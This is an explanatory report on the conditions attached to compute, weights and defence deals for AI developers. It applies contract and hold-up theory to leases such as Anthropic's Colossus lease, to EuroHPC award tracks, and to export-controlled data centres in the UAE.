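# The terms on which AI developers accept computing power, model weights and military support from governments and foreign states

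## What AI developers accept from outside, and why conditions come with it

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI), from university groups to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on resources that belong to others. Researchers apply for time on public supercomputers. Companies rent data centres, sometimes abroad, as with Stargate UAE, a complex in Abu Dhabi that is intended to serve OpenAI. Many developers start from a model that others have trained, and several of the largest receive money, data and security help from defence agencies. The governments, companies and agencies that provide these resources, at home or abroad, rarely do so without conditions. Some conditions limit what the finished AI may do or what its developers may publish. Others give the provider a share in the company or a say in running it.

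The conditions tend to constrain a developer more when the provider can still take away something the developer relies on.

### What changes hands

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The industry usually measures it in chip-hours or in megawatts of electrical power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic leases from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has over 220,000 graphics processors and 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic leased it mainly to answer requests from users of its Claude models, which requires compute around the clock, whereas training a model is a single large job. In both cases, the developer receives compute hour by hour. The owner of the cluster cannot take back hours already used or a trained model that the developer has copied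 off the machines, but it can switch off the cluster at any time.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, subject to a licence. Once the weights are delivered, the provider loses almost all control over them. It can withhold the next version or sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot recall copies. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. If customers can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can cut off their access, just as a data centre's owner can cut the power to a cluster.

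Military support combines several kinds of help, and developers provide help in return. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern agreements made in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, between the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) and four developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could also give the companies benchmark datasets for military tasks and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. The companies had to provide access to their best models, forecasts of the risks that coming models might bring, and staff for simulated crises. OpenAI later agreed to place its own engineers with military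 units.

To work on secret material, a developer also needs security clearances for its staff, and facilities and networks that the government has approved for such material. The state can revoke a person's clearance, which ends their access to the files and rooms, though they still know what they have already seen. It can also disconnect a company from a classified network, or stop sending datasets and threat briefings. Help against theft of the model weights, such as warnings about foreign hackers or tests of a company's defences, has a more lasting benefit because the company keeps the security improvements after the help stops.

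These resources reach developers in five main legal forms:

- Competitive allocation: a public body awards computing time to the applications it ranks highest.
- Lease: the owner of a cluster lets the developer use it for a fee and remains the owner.
- Licence: a rights-holder or a government permits a specified act, such as altering a model or exporting chips.
- Other transaction agreement: a US contract for research or prototypes that lies outside most ordinary procurement rules.
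- Shareholding: the provider receives part of the company, with or without votes.

One relationship can combine several kinds of support. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing capacity and own non-voting shares in it.

### Why no agreement covers every case

A contract is incomplete when events can occur for which it has no usable clause. Almost all long contracts are incomplete, and *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard reasons. It is expensive to write down every contingency, and the parties do not know of some of them. Going to court is slow and expensive. Even a clear clause may not help much, because one party can put pressure on the other by threatening delay. For example, a newspaper whose printer threatens to remove the press cannot wait for a judge, even if the printer is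 plainly in breach.

AI makes the drafting even harder because what is being bought changes during the contract. The July 2025 agreements were for prototypes. The Pentagon added deliverables through amendments as the work went on, and in early 2026 it fell out with Anthropic while they were negotiating use on classified networks.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguish the specific rights that parties write into a contract from residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract does not settle. They more or less equate residual control with ownership. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book and then finds that a further print run would be profitable. The contract does not provide for one, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

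The same reasoning applies to a leased cluster. If a power shortage halves the site's output and the lease has no clause on whose jobs stop first, the site's owner decides. A better contract leaves fewer such decisions to the owner but does not eliminate them. *Going Headless?* (2026), a paper on specialised AI firms that sell through a larger company's AI platform, reaches much the same conclusion about negotiated partnerships. They protect the smaller firm better than public terms of access do, but the platform usually still controls how it routes requests and ranks suppliers.

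Under Grossman and Hart's definition, the owner keeps every right that it has not given away, except those that a government or some other party has taken by force. This exception matters more here than in the book trade, because a government that supplies a developer is both a contracting party and a lawmaker. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), gives an example that did not involve a supply agreement. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions, but no clause in a lease or a research contract would have prevented them. In a footnote, Klein and his co-authors raised a similar worry about private investment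 in politically unstable countries, which they called "opportunistic".

### Hold-up

Residual control matters more when a developer would lose money by leaving its provider. This is usually the case, because the developer has spent money that only pays off with that provider. It is then exposed to hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made investments it cannot recover.

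Klein and colleagues calculate how much such a demand could take, using the example of a printer who installs a press for one publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would fetch $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, so $3,000 a day depends on it staying where it is. They call this amount the quasi-rent. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, the first can push the price down by at most $2,000, the difference between the two offers. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk.

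Suppose using a cluster is worth 100 to a developer before any fee, and the developer's next-best alternative is worth 20 after all costs. To use the cluster, the developer must first spend 40 on rewriting software and retraining staff, which it cannot recover. For simplicity, the cluster costs the provider nothing to run and has no other customer. Their joint gain is 100 − 40 = 60, more than the 20 the developer could get elsewhere, so the deal ought to go ahead.

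Then the provider reopens the terms. The developer cannot recover the 40, so it compares only the 100 from staying with the 20 from leaving, and it will accept a fee of up to 80 to stay. The two sides bargain over this surplus of 80. If they split it equally, the fee is 40 and the developer ends with 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. If the provider takes all of it, the fee is 80 and the developer ends with 100 − 80 − 40 = −20.

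The equal split leaves the developer as well off as if it had never used the cluster, because it paid the whole cost of adapting and received half of the benefit. With any share below one half, it loses by taking part, and a developer that foresees this stays away or adapts less than it should. Economists are interested in this effect on investment. In Grossman and Hart's model, the later bargaining always leads to an efficient use of the assets, but the earlier investment suffers because each side knows who will have the stronger bargaining position.

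Two remedies, a fixed term and a second supplier, change the calculation. In this example, the fixed term covers the cluster's whole useful life at an agreed fee of 30, and the second supplier's cluster is worth 70 to the developer after its fee.

| Arrangement | Developer's result if later bargaining splits the surplus equally | Developer's result if the provider takes the whole surplus |
|---|---|---|
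| No protection | 20 | −20 |
| Fee fixed at 30 for the whole period | 30 | 30 |
| Fee fixed at that rate for half the period | 25 | 5 |
| Second supplier, same adaptation works there | 45 | 30 |
| Second supplier, adaptation must be repeated | 25 | −10 |

The half-length term shows how quickly protection runs out. If the provider will take everything once it can, the fixed fee has to cover four-fifths of the period for the developer to do as well as it would have with its original alternative. A second supplier helps much less if the developer has to pay the 40 again to move there. The developer would then have done better to go to the second supplier from the start, for a result of 30.

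Anthropic's purchases of compute use both remedies, several suppliers and long terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the prospectus, which lists about $450 billion of cloud agreements over seven to ten years. Most are noncancelable, and they include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic owes those three their money "regardless of actual usage", so it carries the risk of a fall in demand. Some risk to supply also remains despite the long terms. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the prospectus warns that the big cloud companies have AI models of their own and might favour them when they allocate capacity.

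The SpaceX lease initially offered far less protection. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. In CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, Musk described the arrangement as 180 days followed by that notice period. He promised a "reasonable off-ramp", but added that if compute became scarce "we might need it back at some point". Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the terms had since changed. Under the October version, neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. By then the monthly bill was due to reach about $3.1 billion. Even so, the firm commitment lasts only months, although the lease's stated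 term extends into 2029.

Musk's off-ramp is a softer kind of protection, which Klein and his co-authors call an implicit contract. A provider that takes advantage of one customer loses future business from others who hear of it. That restrains a cloud company with many customers, but it probably restrains a state less when the state is the only supplier, as with clearances.

Whether a written contract can prevent hold-up also depends on which party benefits from the investment. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. If the investment raises value for the party making it, as in the cluster example, a contract can protect it even if the parties can renegotiate, because the developer can always insist on the original terms. If it raises value for the other party, the contract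 may not protect it. In their example, a supplier spends $8,000 to adapt equipment, which raises its value to the customer from $10,000 to $22,000. The customer has an option to buy at $15,000 but lets it lapse and offers $1,000. The supplier accepts because it would otherwise lose its entire $8,000. A developer that tailors a model to one defence agency's needs looks more like this supplier than like the tenant of a cluster.

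People are less ruthless, or less fearful, than the theory assumes. In laboratory games by Hoppe and Schmitz, which Yao and colleagues report, sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs with no contract, where the theory predicts none would. The figure was 67.2% with an option that the buyer could abandon and renegotiate, and 90.9% with one that ruled out renegotiation. These were single encounters over 8 to 22 euros, so the percentages do not transfer to data centres. The order of the results fits the theory better than their levels do, since hold-up discourages investment and firm terms restore most of it.

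The government can also be the one at risk. Before the dispute, Claude was among the few models available on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. An agency that has built its work around one model has sunk costs too. In May 2026 the Pentagon applied the second-supplier remedy as a customer, announcing agreements with eight other companies. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that it wanted to diversify its suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

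### Four questions to put to a deal

The headline value of a deal is a poor guide to its terms, because control over anything the agreement doesn't specify goes to whoever it leaves in charge. Four questions are a better guide.

An agreement may list forbidden uses of a model, but someone still has to decide doubtful cases, and someone has to be able to see what the model is doing.

The provider may choose the developer's research projects, review papers before publication or ask to test a model before release. Even without such rights, it may influence which topics the developer studies, because the next allocation of computing time depends on the provider's goodwill.

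One question is who owns the resulting weights, patents and data, and who owns the company itself. Non-voting shares, such as those Google and Amazon hold in Anthropic, give their holders a claim on the company's profits but no say in electing its board.

The terms for ending the arrangement cover the notice period, what each side keeps afterwards, and who bears the cost of adaptation that has become useless. For a developer that has already spent 40 and has an alternative worth 20, they also determine how freely the other three terms can be renegotiated.

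## Public computing programmes: how time is allocated and what is owed in return

Several governments own supercomputers and let outside researchers and companies use them, often free of charge. In return they ask for reports, publicity and sometimes the finished model. The European Union does this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), a public body in Luxembourg whose board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating countries and three private members. The JU had selected 19 "AI Factories" by March 2026, according to its *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). An AI Factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, with data facilities, training and staff who help users. The largest should have about 25,000 AI processors each.

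The EU controls 35% to 50% of the capacity of these machines, depending on the class of machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and the host countries control the rest. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), companies on the industrial tracks can receive up to 30% of the EU's share, and AI for science up to 25%. Industrial users therefore get at most 15% of a machine's total capacity, even where the EU holds half.

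### One application, from call to final report

Suppose a startup in Lyon with fifteen employees wants to train a model that summarises medical records, and expects to need 400,000 chip-hours.

It qualifies because it is in an EU member state. Applicants from many other countries also qualify. For time on machines acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the United Kingdom, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the eligible countries. For newer machines, eligibility depends on whether the applicant's country has joined one of two EU funding programmes, Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. These rules are based on where an organisation is located and do not mention who owns it.

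The Lyon startup will pay nothing. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* states that access to the Finnish supercomputer is free to AI startups and other small and medium-sized companies "for innovation purposes". Other industrial users can buy time. The OECD calls the free access an in-kind compute subsidy, because it replaces a cloud bill. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the startup would save €800,000.

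The applicant must then choose a track. Most of the hours below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide for applicants by the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC (high-performance computing). A node is one server in the cluster and usually holds several AI processors, so node-hours and chip-hours are different units.

| Track | Users | Size of award | Longest period | Decision |
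|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 chip-hours | 3 months | 2 working days, technical check |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | 10,000 to 50,000 chip-hours | 3 months | 4 working days, technical check |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2,400,000 chip-hours | 12 months | 2 weeks after the cut-off date, on innovation and impact |
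| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after the cut-off date, on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of the plan |

The March 2026 slides give twelve months for the science track, so EuroHPC may have lengthened it since the guide appeared.

Applicants to the two small tracks do not compete with each other. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises to process applications in the order they arrive, with "no competitive selection process". EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* also offers first-in, first-out processing, along with help from an expert at the chosen factory. Neither track gives the Lyon startup enough hours, so it applies for Large Scale access. That track has two cut-off dates a month, and a panel called the Industrial Innovation Group judges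 the proposals.

Companies that have already won an award from the EIC Accelerator, an EU fund for startups, skip the panel's evaluation and get priority. EU-funded research projects get the same treatment on the science track. This saves the reviewers work but puts newcomers at a disadvantage when computing time is scarce.

Under EuroHPC's earlier call for AI projects (EuroHPC JU, 2024), since replaced by the present tracks, the site that would host a project first checked whether it was technically feasible. Two independent experts then scored the proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria, and it needed at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total. Proposals that met these thresholds received time in order of arrival until the hours ran out. On three of the six machines, the whole offer was equal to a single award, so the first proposal to pass took all the time, and a better one that arrived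 later got nothing.

Under its current general terms, EuroHPC JU asks the startup, like other users, to acknowledge the resources in related publications, contribute to publicity events and submit a report when the allocation ends. Each call can add conditions. The duty to acknowledge the resources does not itself oblige the startup to publish anything. By contrast, EuroHPC's general offer to European organisations is for "Open Science research" whose results become openly accessible. None of the three general duties gives EuroHPC a share in the model or the company, or stops the startup from selling what it has built.

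The 2024 call was stricter in several ways that a company would notice:

- The report was due within three months of the end of the project. If it did not arrive, EuroHPC could turn away future proposals from any member of the research group.
- EuroHPC could publish the report, with the names of the team, one year after the allocation ended. A company had to write it with competitors in mind.
- The applicant promised not to use the results for military purposes.

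The call set no end date for the military clause. A startup that accepted the clause and later wanted to supply a defence ministry would have had to leave the model covered by the clause out of the deal or ask EuroHPC for a waiver. By then, EuroHPC could have done little to enforce the clause except refuse the company more computing time, which would matter only if the company still needed public machines. The short list of general duties in the current FAQs does not mention military use and refers applicants to the documents for each call.

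Under the 2024 terms, the total award could not change, but applicants who lost time to a technical problem could ask for an extension if they told the review office before the allocation ended. The call named no other grounds for an extension, so if the Lyon startup used only 300,000 of its 400,000 hours because its data arrived late, it would have no obvious claim to more time. A project that needs more hours or more than twelve months has to apply again under the terms then in force.

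EuroHPC can change those terms. Under a regulation that took effect in July 2024, its Governing Board sets special access conditions for the AI supercomputers, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. A change would not harm a startup that has finished training. But a startup that has rewritten its software for a particular machine and needs a second award is in the same position as the cluster tenant who has already spent 40 on adapting. It can apply to other EuroHPC machines, but they use different chips and the same board sets the conditions for all of them.

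### More hours in exchange for the model

The EU has asked for more in return when it has given more. In November 2023 the Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition that would give four startups access to a supercomputer, according to Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’*. The EU-funded project AI-BOOST ran the competition and EuroHPC supplied the machines, according to IEU Monitoring.

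The Commission announced the winners in June 2024: Lingua Custodia from France, Multiverse Computing from Spain, Textgain from Belgium and Tilde from Latvia. They shared 8 million chip-hours, or 2 million each, and €1 million in prize money. They had a year to develop their models, after which each had to either release its model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings.

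That "or" let a winning company keep its weights secret and write a paper, or release the weights for research and still sell commercial licences. Tilde trained TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, and put its more than 30 billion parameters (individual weights) online for anyone to download. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) notes that Tilde used both LUMI and Jupiter, EuroHPC's large machine in Germany.

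The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* sets out stricter conditions for the successor competition, which has a deadline of April 2026. Applicants must be under EU control as well as established in the EU, whereas the ordinary eligibility rules don't require EU control. They must also commit to open science, comply with the EU's AI Act and give the community broad access to the resulting models. In return they get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year. On a single machine the size of Jupiter, with 24,000 superchips, that share would be about 5.3 million chip-hours.

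Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Switzerland's Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on the centre's Alps machine, and released it in September 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Lemke and Schneider count 10,752 superchips in Alps.

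A standard rule of thumb gives the training cost as six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training Apertus would take roughly 4.4 million chip-hours if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for the superchips in Alps. The whole of Alps could do that in 17 days. In practice, training takes longer because chips fail and teams run experiments first. Even without those delays, the run would exceed the 2.4 million hours that a EuroHPC Large Scale award allows, so a company could not have trained Apertus on a single such award.

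A company would not have had the same security either. ETH Zurich runs the supercomputing centre, so one of the developers was also the provider, and no outside owner could reopen the terms halfway through. Klein et al. had this remedy in mind for hold-up, in which the user of an asset owns it. The team published the model because openness was the purpose of the project.

### How other governments hand out compute

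The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource resembles the EU scheme. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, and UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, invites applications for time on it. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended giving the state more control, through programme directors who could steer computing time towards projects of national importance. It also recommended expanding the whole resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Under such a system, a researcher has to interest a director in the topic as well as satisfy the reviewers.

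In the United States, companies supply much of what the public computing programme offers. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, together with other federal agencies and private partners. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and support. Researchers and educators at US institutions apply to the programme, but those who use donated credits are also bound by the cloud company's terms. The companies decide whether to donate again.

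The IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024, pays up to 40% of the cost of chip time that eligible users buy from private data centres. This subsidy gives the state no shares in the user. The mission also makes much larger awards, under separate agreements, to companies that build national models, and any stake for the state would have to come from those agreements. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, and gave it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, or nine times what each winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge received. South Korea's national model competition also concentrates support on a few companies.

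Canada went further and backed a single company's purchases. In December 2024 it promised the Toronto developer Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new data centre in Canada. The main condition concerns where the money is spent, because the government wanted to bring a data centre to the country as well as help Cohere. Cohere deals day to day with a private data-centre operator, so its exposure is closer to that of a commercial tenant than to the Lyon startup's.

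These differences affect who can put pressure on the developer. A EuroHPC user depends on a public board for its next award, while an Indian user with a discount can move its work to another data centre on the list. Cohere could lose a subsidy and keep its machines if it could afford the full bill.

### How much of a large model an award can train

The largest AI models need far more compute than any of these awards provides. Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, in the range of outside estimates for the largest models of 2025, on chips that again sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

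5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours.

| Compute | Chip-hours | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Playground award | 5,000 | 0.001% |
| Largest Fast Lane award | 50,000 | 0.01% |
| One winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge | 2 million | 0.6% |
| Largest Large Scale award | 2.4 million | 0.7% |
| 2.5% of a machine like Jupiter for a year | 5.3 million | 1.5% |
| Sarvam's award | 18 million | 5% |
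| A whole 25,000-processor AI Factory for a year | 219 million | 63% |

The figures overstate what the older machines can do. Leonardo in Italy and several smaller EuroHPC systems use Nvidia's A100 chip, whose theoretical maximum for this kind of work is about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, less than the sustained speed assumed here. At 40% of that maximum, 2 million hours would cover about 0.2% of the run.

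At the assumed speed, the 220,000 processors that Anthropic leases at Colossus 1 would finish the job in 66 days. A company with that much compute would gain little from an extra 2 million hours, and it would not give up control of a model to get them. It also would not qualify for free time, which the industrial tracks reserve for small and medium-sized companies.

The terms of public compute bind university groups, startups and national projects, for whom one award may cover most of the work. A duty to publish can strongly influence research on models of 10 to 70 billion parameters. If a government required a safety test with every award of this size, the requirement would not cover the most capable models, because their developers do not need the award. It would still cover many companies that adapt an existing model, since that takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

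Larger public machines could change this. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 processors each, costing €4 billion to €5 billion apiece. One could complete the run in about 145 days if a single developer had the whole site. That seems unlikely under rules like the present ones, which divide machines among many users. Private investors would also provide part of the money, and they will presumably want paying customers. Scientific Computing World's *EuroHPC launches AI Gigafactories call to expand Europe's sovereign AI computing capacity* describes plans for up to seven sites with more than €20 billion in private investment.

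### Do the conditions put companies off?

The argument for conditions is that taxpayers pay for the chips and electricity, while a company that trains a product on a public machine keeps the profit. Requiring a report at least lets the funder learn what worked. Requiring open weights does more, because others can build on the model without paying to train it again. At €2 per chip-hour, the Apertus run would have cost about €9 million, which nobody who starts from Apertus has to spend again. The argument for favouring small companies is that public time is scarce, and giving it to a company that can rent its own chips leaves less for university groups and startups.

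Companies whose product is the model can object that releasing the weights gives them to competitors, including foreign ones that paid nothing towards the machine. Open release is also in tension with the EU's own aims. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge admits only companies under EU control, but if "broad community access" means that anyone can download the models, an American cloud company can sell them immediately.

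Some conditions deter companies more than others. Writing a report and attending an event might take one employee of the Lyon startup a few weeks, in return for €800,000 of free compute, so it would be odd to refuse on those grounds. Handing over the weights could cost a company more than the compute was worth, since 2 million hours at the same price come to €4 million and a successful model may bring in far more. The Large AI Grand Challenge avoided much of this problem by accepting published findings instead of weights.

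Lemke and Schneider offer the best independent evidence on why companies might stay away from the AI Factories, and it has little to do with publication duties. Their study of the first thirteen concluded that they suit research on medium-sized models but will not by themselves boost commercial AI across the EU. All but two have a university or research organisation as a partner. Only slightly more than half have a partner that is from the private sector or whose role is to support it, and just three connect users with investors or other funders. A company that suddenly needs twice as many chips can pay a commercial cloud provider for them, but at an AI Factory it has to apply again. On this account, companies stay away because the factories are inflexible and have too few commercial contacts. However, the study compares machines, partners and locations, and did not test how companies respond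 to different conditions.

EuroHPC seems to have learned a similar lesson about procedure. It takes four to six months to review applications to its traditional tracks for large scientific projects. It took about one month for the 2024 AI call, and takes between two days and two weeks for the current industrial tracks. The duties to acknowledge, publicise and report still apply. If more companies now apply, the delay was probably a greater obstacle than those duties.

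The ordinary industrial tracks do not require companies to release a model, so the effect of that duty is better judged by comparing the Frontier AI Grand Challenge with the Large Scale track. A capable company that turns down 5 million hours with a duty to share its model, and takes 2.4 million without one, gives up roughly 2.6 million hours to keep its weights.

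## Computing capacity in a foreign state: export licences, site security and who runs the machines

The companies that build the largest AI models need far more electricity and capital than a public computing programme can offer, and since 2025 several have sought both in the Persian Gulf.

A data centre deal in the Gulf usually has six parties. The host state provides land, power and permits, and a local company close to the state puts up the buildings. An American developer brings its models, a cloud operator runs the servers, and a chip maker, almost always Nvidia, supplies the processors. The sixth party is the US Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether the chips may go to the Gulf.

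The developer therefore depends on two governments. The host state can cut the power to machines that are already running. The United States cannot do that from Washington, but it can block the next delivery of chips, which everyone involved will eventually want.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 as its first Stargate data centre outside the United States. Its partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The planned capacity is 1 gigawatt (GW), on a campus that the US and the UAE want to expand to 5 GW. Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centers was building the 1 GW cluster and would complete the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. G42 gave no dates for the other 800 MW or for the rest of the campus.

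OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster in Khazna's buildings. The partners have not published their contracts, so outsiders cannot compare the fee or notice period with those in Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, which SpaceX had to disclose to investors.

The UAE's AI minister said in January 2026 that the project would cost more than $30 billion, 50% more than the first estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). He was referring to the whole 5 GW campus, so the figure probably leaves out most of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the roughly 2.5 million processors that 5 GW could power would alone cost $75 billion.

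By late 2026 the first phase was close to completion but behind its latest schedule. In June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) gave the third quarter as the target. In El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an executive at a state-owned AI company later said that work had never stopped during the war with Iran and that the first 200 MW were almost finished. At the end of October, probably no capacity was operating, but Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, still expected the first 200 MW before the end of the year.

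In May 2025, Reuters reported on a draft agreement between the US and the UAE that would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 500,000 chips would fill the 1 GW cluster and G42's 100,000 would use 200 MW. The US rule that now governs these exports does not include the 500,000 figure or G42's share.

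In return, the UAE promised to match its building at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. The US approvals depend on this commitment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. G42's cloud company, Core42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Together the sites will have 80 MW, still short of the 200 MW in the first phase of Stargate UAE. The Emirati total is probably higher, because other Emirati investors also put money into American data centres.

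### Who can stop the machines

If a manufacturer ships a rack of Nvidia servers to Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle, different parties can interrupt the rack's use at different stages.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | BIS grants a licence or puts the recipient on a list of approved companies | BIS, by refusing or by changing the list |
| Delivery | The exporter checks who will receive and use the chips, then ships them | Nvidia or the server maker, by declining to sell; BIS, by changing the rules before the shipment |
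| Operation | Khazna supplies the building and cooling, and Oracle and OpenAI run the machines | Khazna and the UAE authorities, by cutting power or access; Oracle, by shutting down servers; OpenAI, by removing its models |
| Reporting and changes of use | The operator checks its customers and asks BIS before giving Chinese companies large amounts of compute | BIS, through penalties and by blocking further chips |

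The exporter has to apply for any licence, but the data centre's operator can also be liable if it knowingly buys illegally exported chips. According to an advisory published by Mondaq, BIS considers the parties to the sale and the risk that the chips will end up in China or support military AI. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Serious cases can also lead to prison terms of up to 20 years and bans on receiving American technology. A ban would probably worry a data centre company more than the fine, since it could not replace obsolete chips.

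No one needs to apply for a licence for this rack, because OpenAI and Oracle are both on the approved list. A company that is not on the list can ask BIS for an opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list.

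### What the United States has authorised

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements that BIS would monitor. The department did not publish the requirements in detail, so it is hard to judge how strict they are. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third as much power as Stargate UAE's first phase.

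According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips go to the UAE.

In July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licences for the UAE's main buyers with standing permission. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups receive advanced chips without a licence:

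- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies and contractors.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries, with no end date.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The eight American companies can also import equipment to guard their sites, such as thermal cameras. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need approval or a licence to receive chips in the UAE in its own name. BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

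G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, said it could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders. She expected Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

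This looks a lot like hold-up, with the local company as the exposed party. G42 is putting up buildings, cooling systems and power connections that are worth far less without advanced chips, and it has no good second supplier. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matches Nvidia's current chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. In Klein and colleagues' terms, nearly the whole quasi-rent is at risk. The US government can now ask for a change in the company's ownership as a condition of further supply, long after the facilities are built.

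OpenAI's permission to import chips does not expire in April, so it could keep bringing them in even if G42 could not. But OpenAI's landlord might then be short of money or in dispute with the US government, which would make it harder for Khazna to finish the remaining 800 MW.

### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft's arrangement with G42 is older and relies more on contract. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's Azure cloud and to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they developed with the American and Emirati governments. It contains binding commitments on security and the responsible use of AI. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke these commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties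 through arbitration in London.

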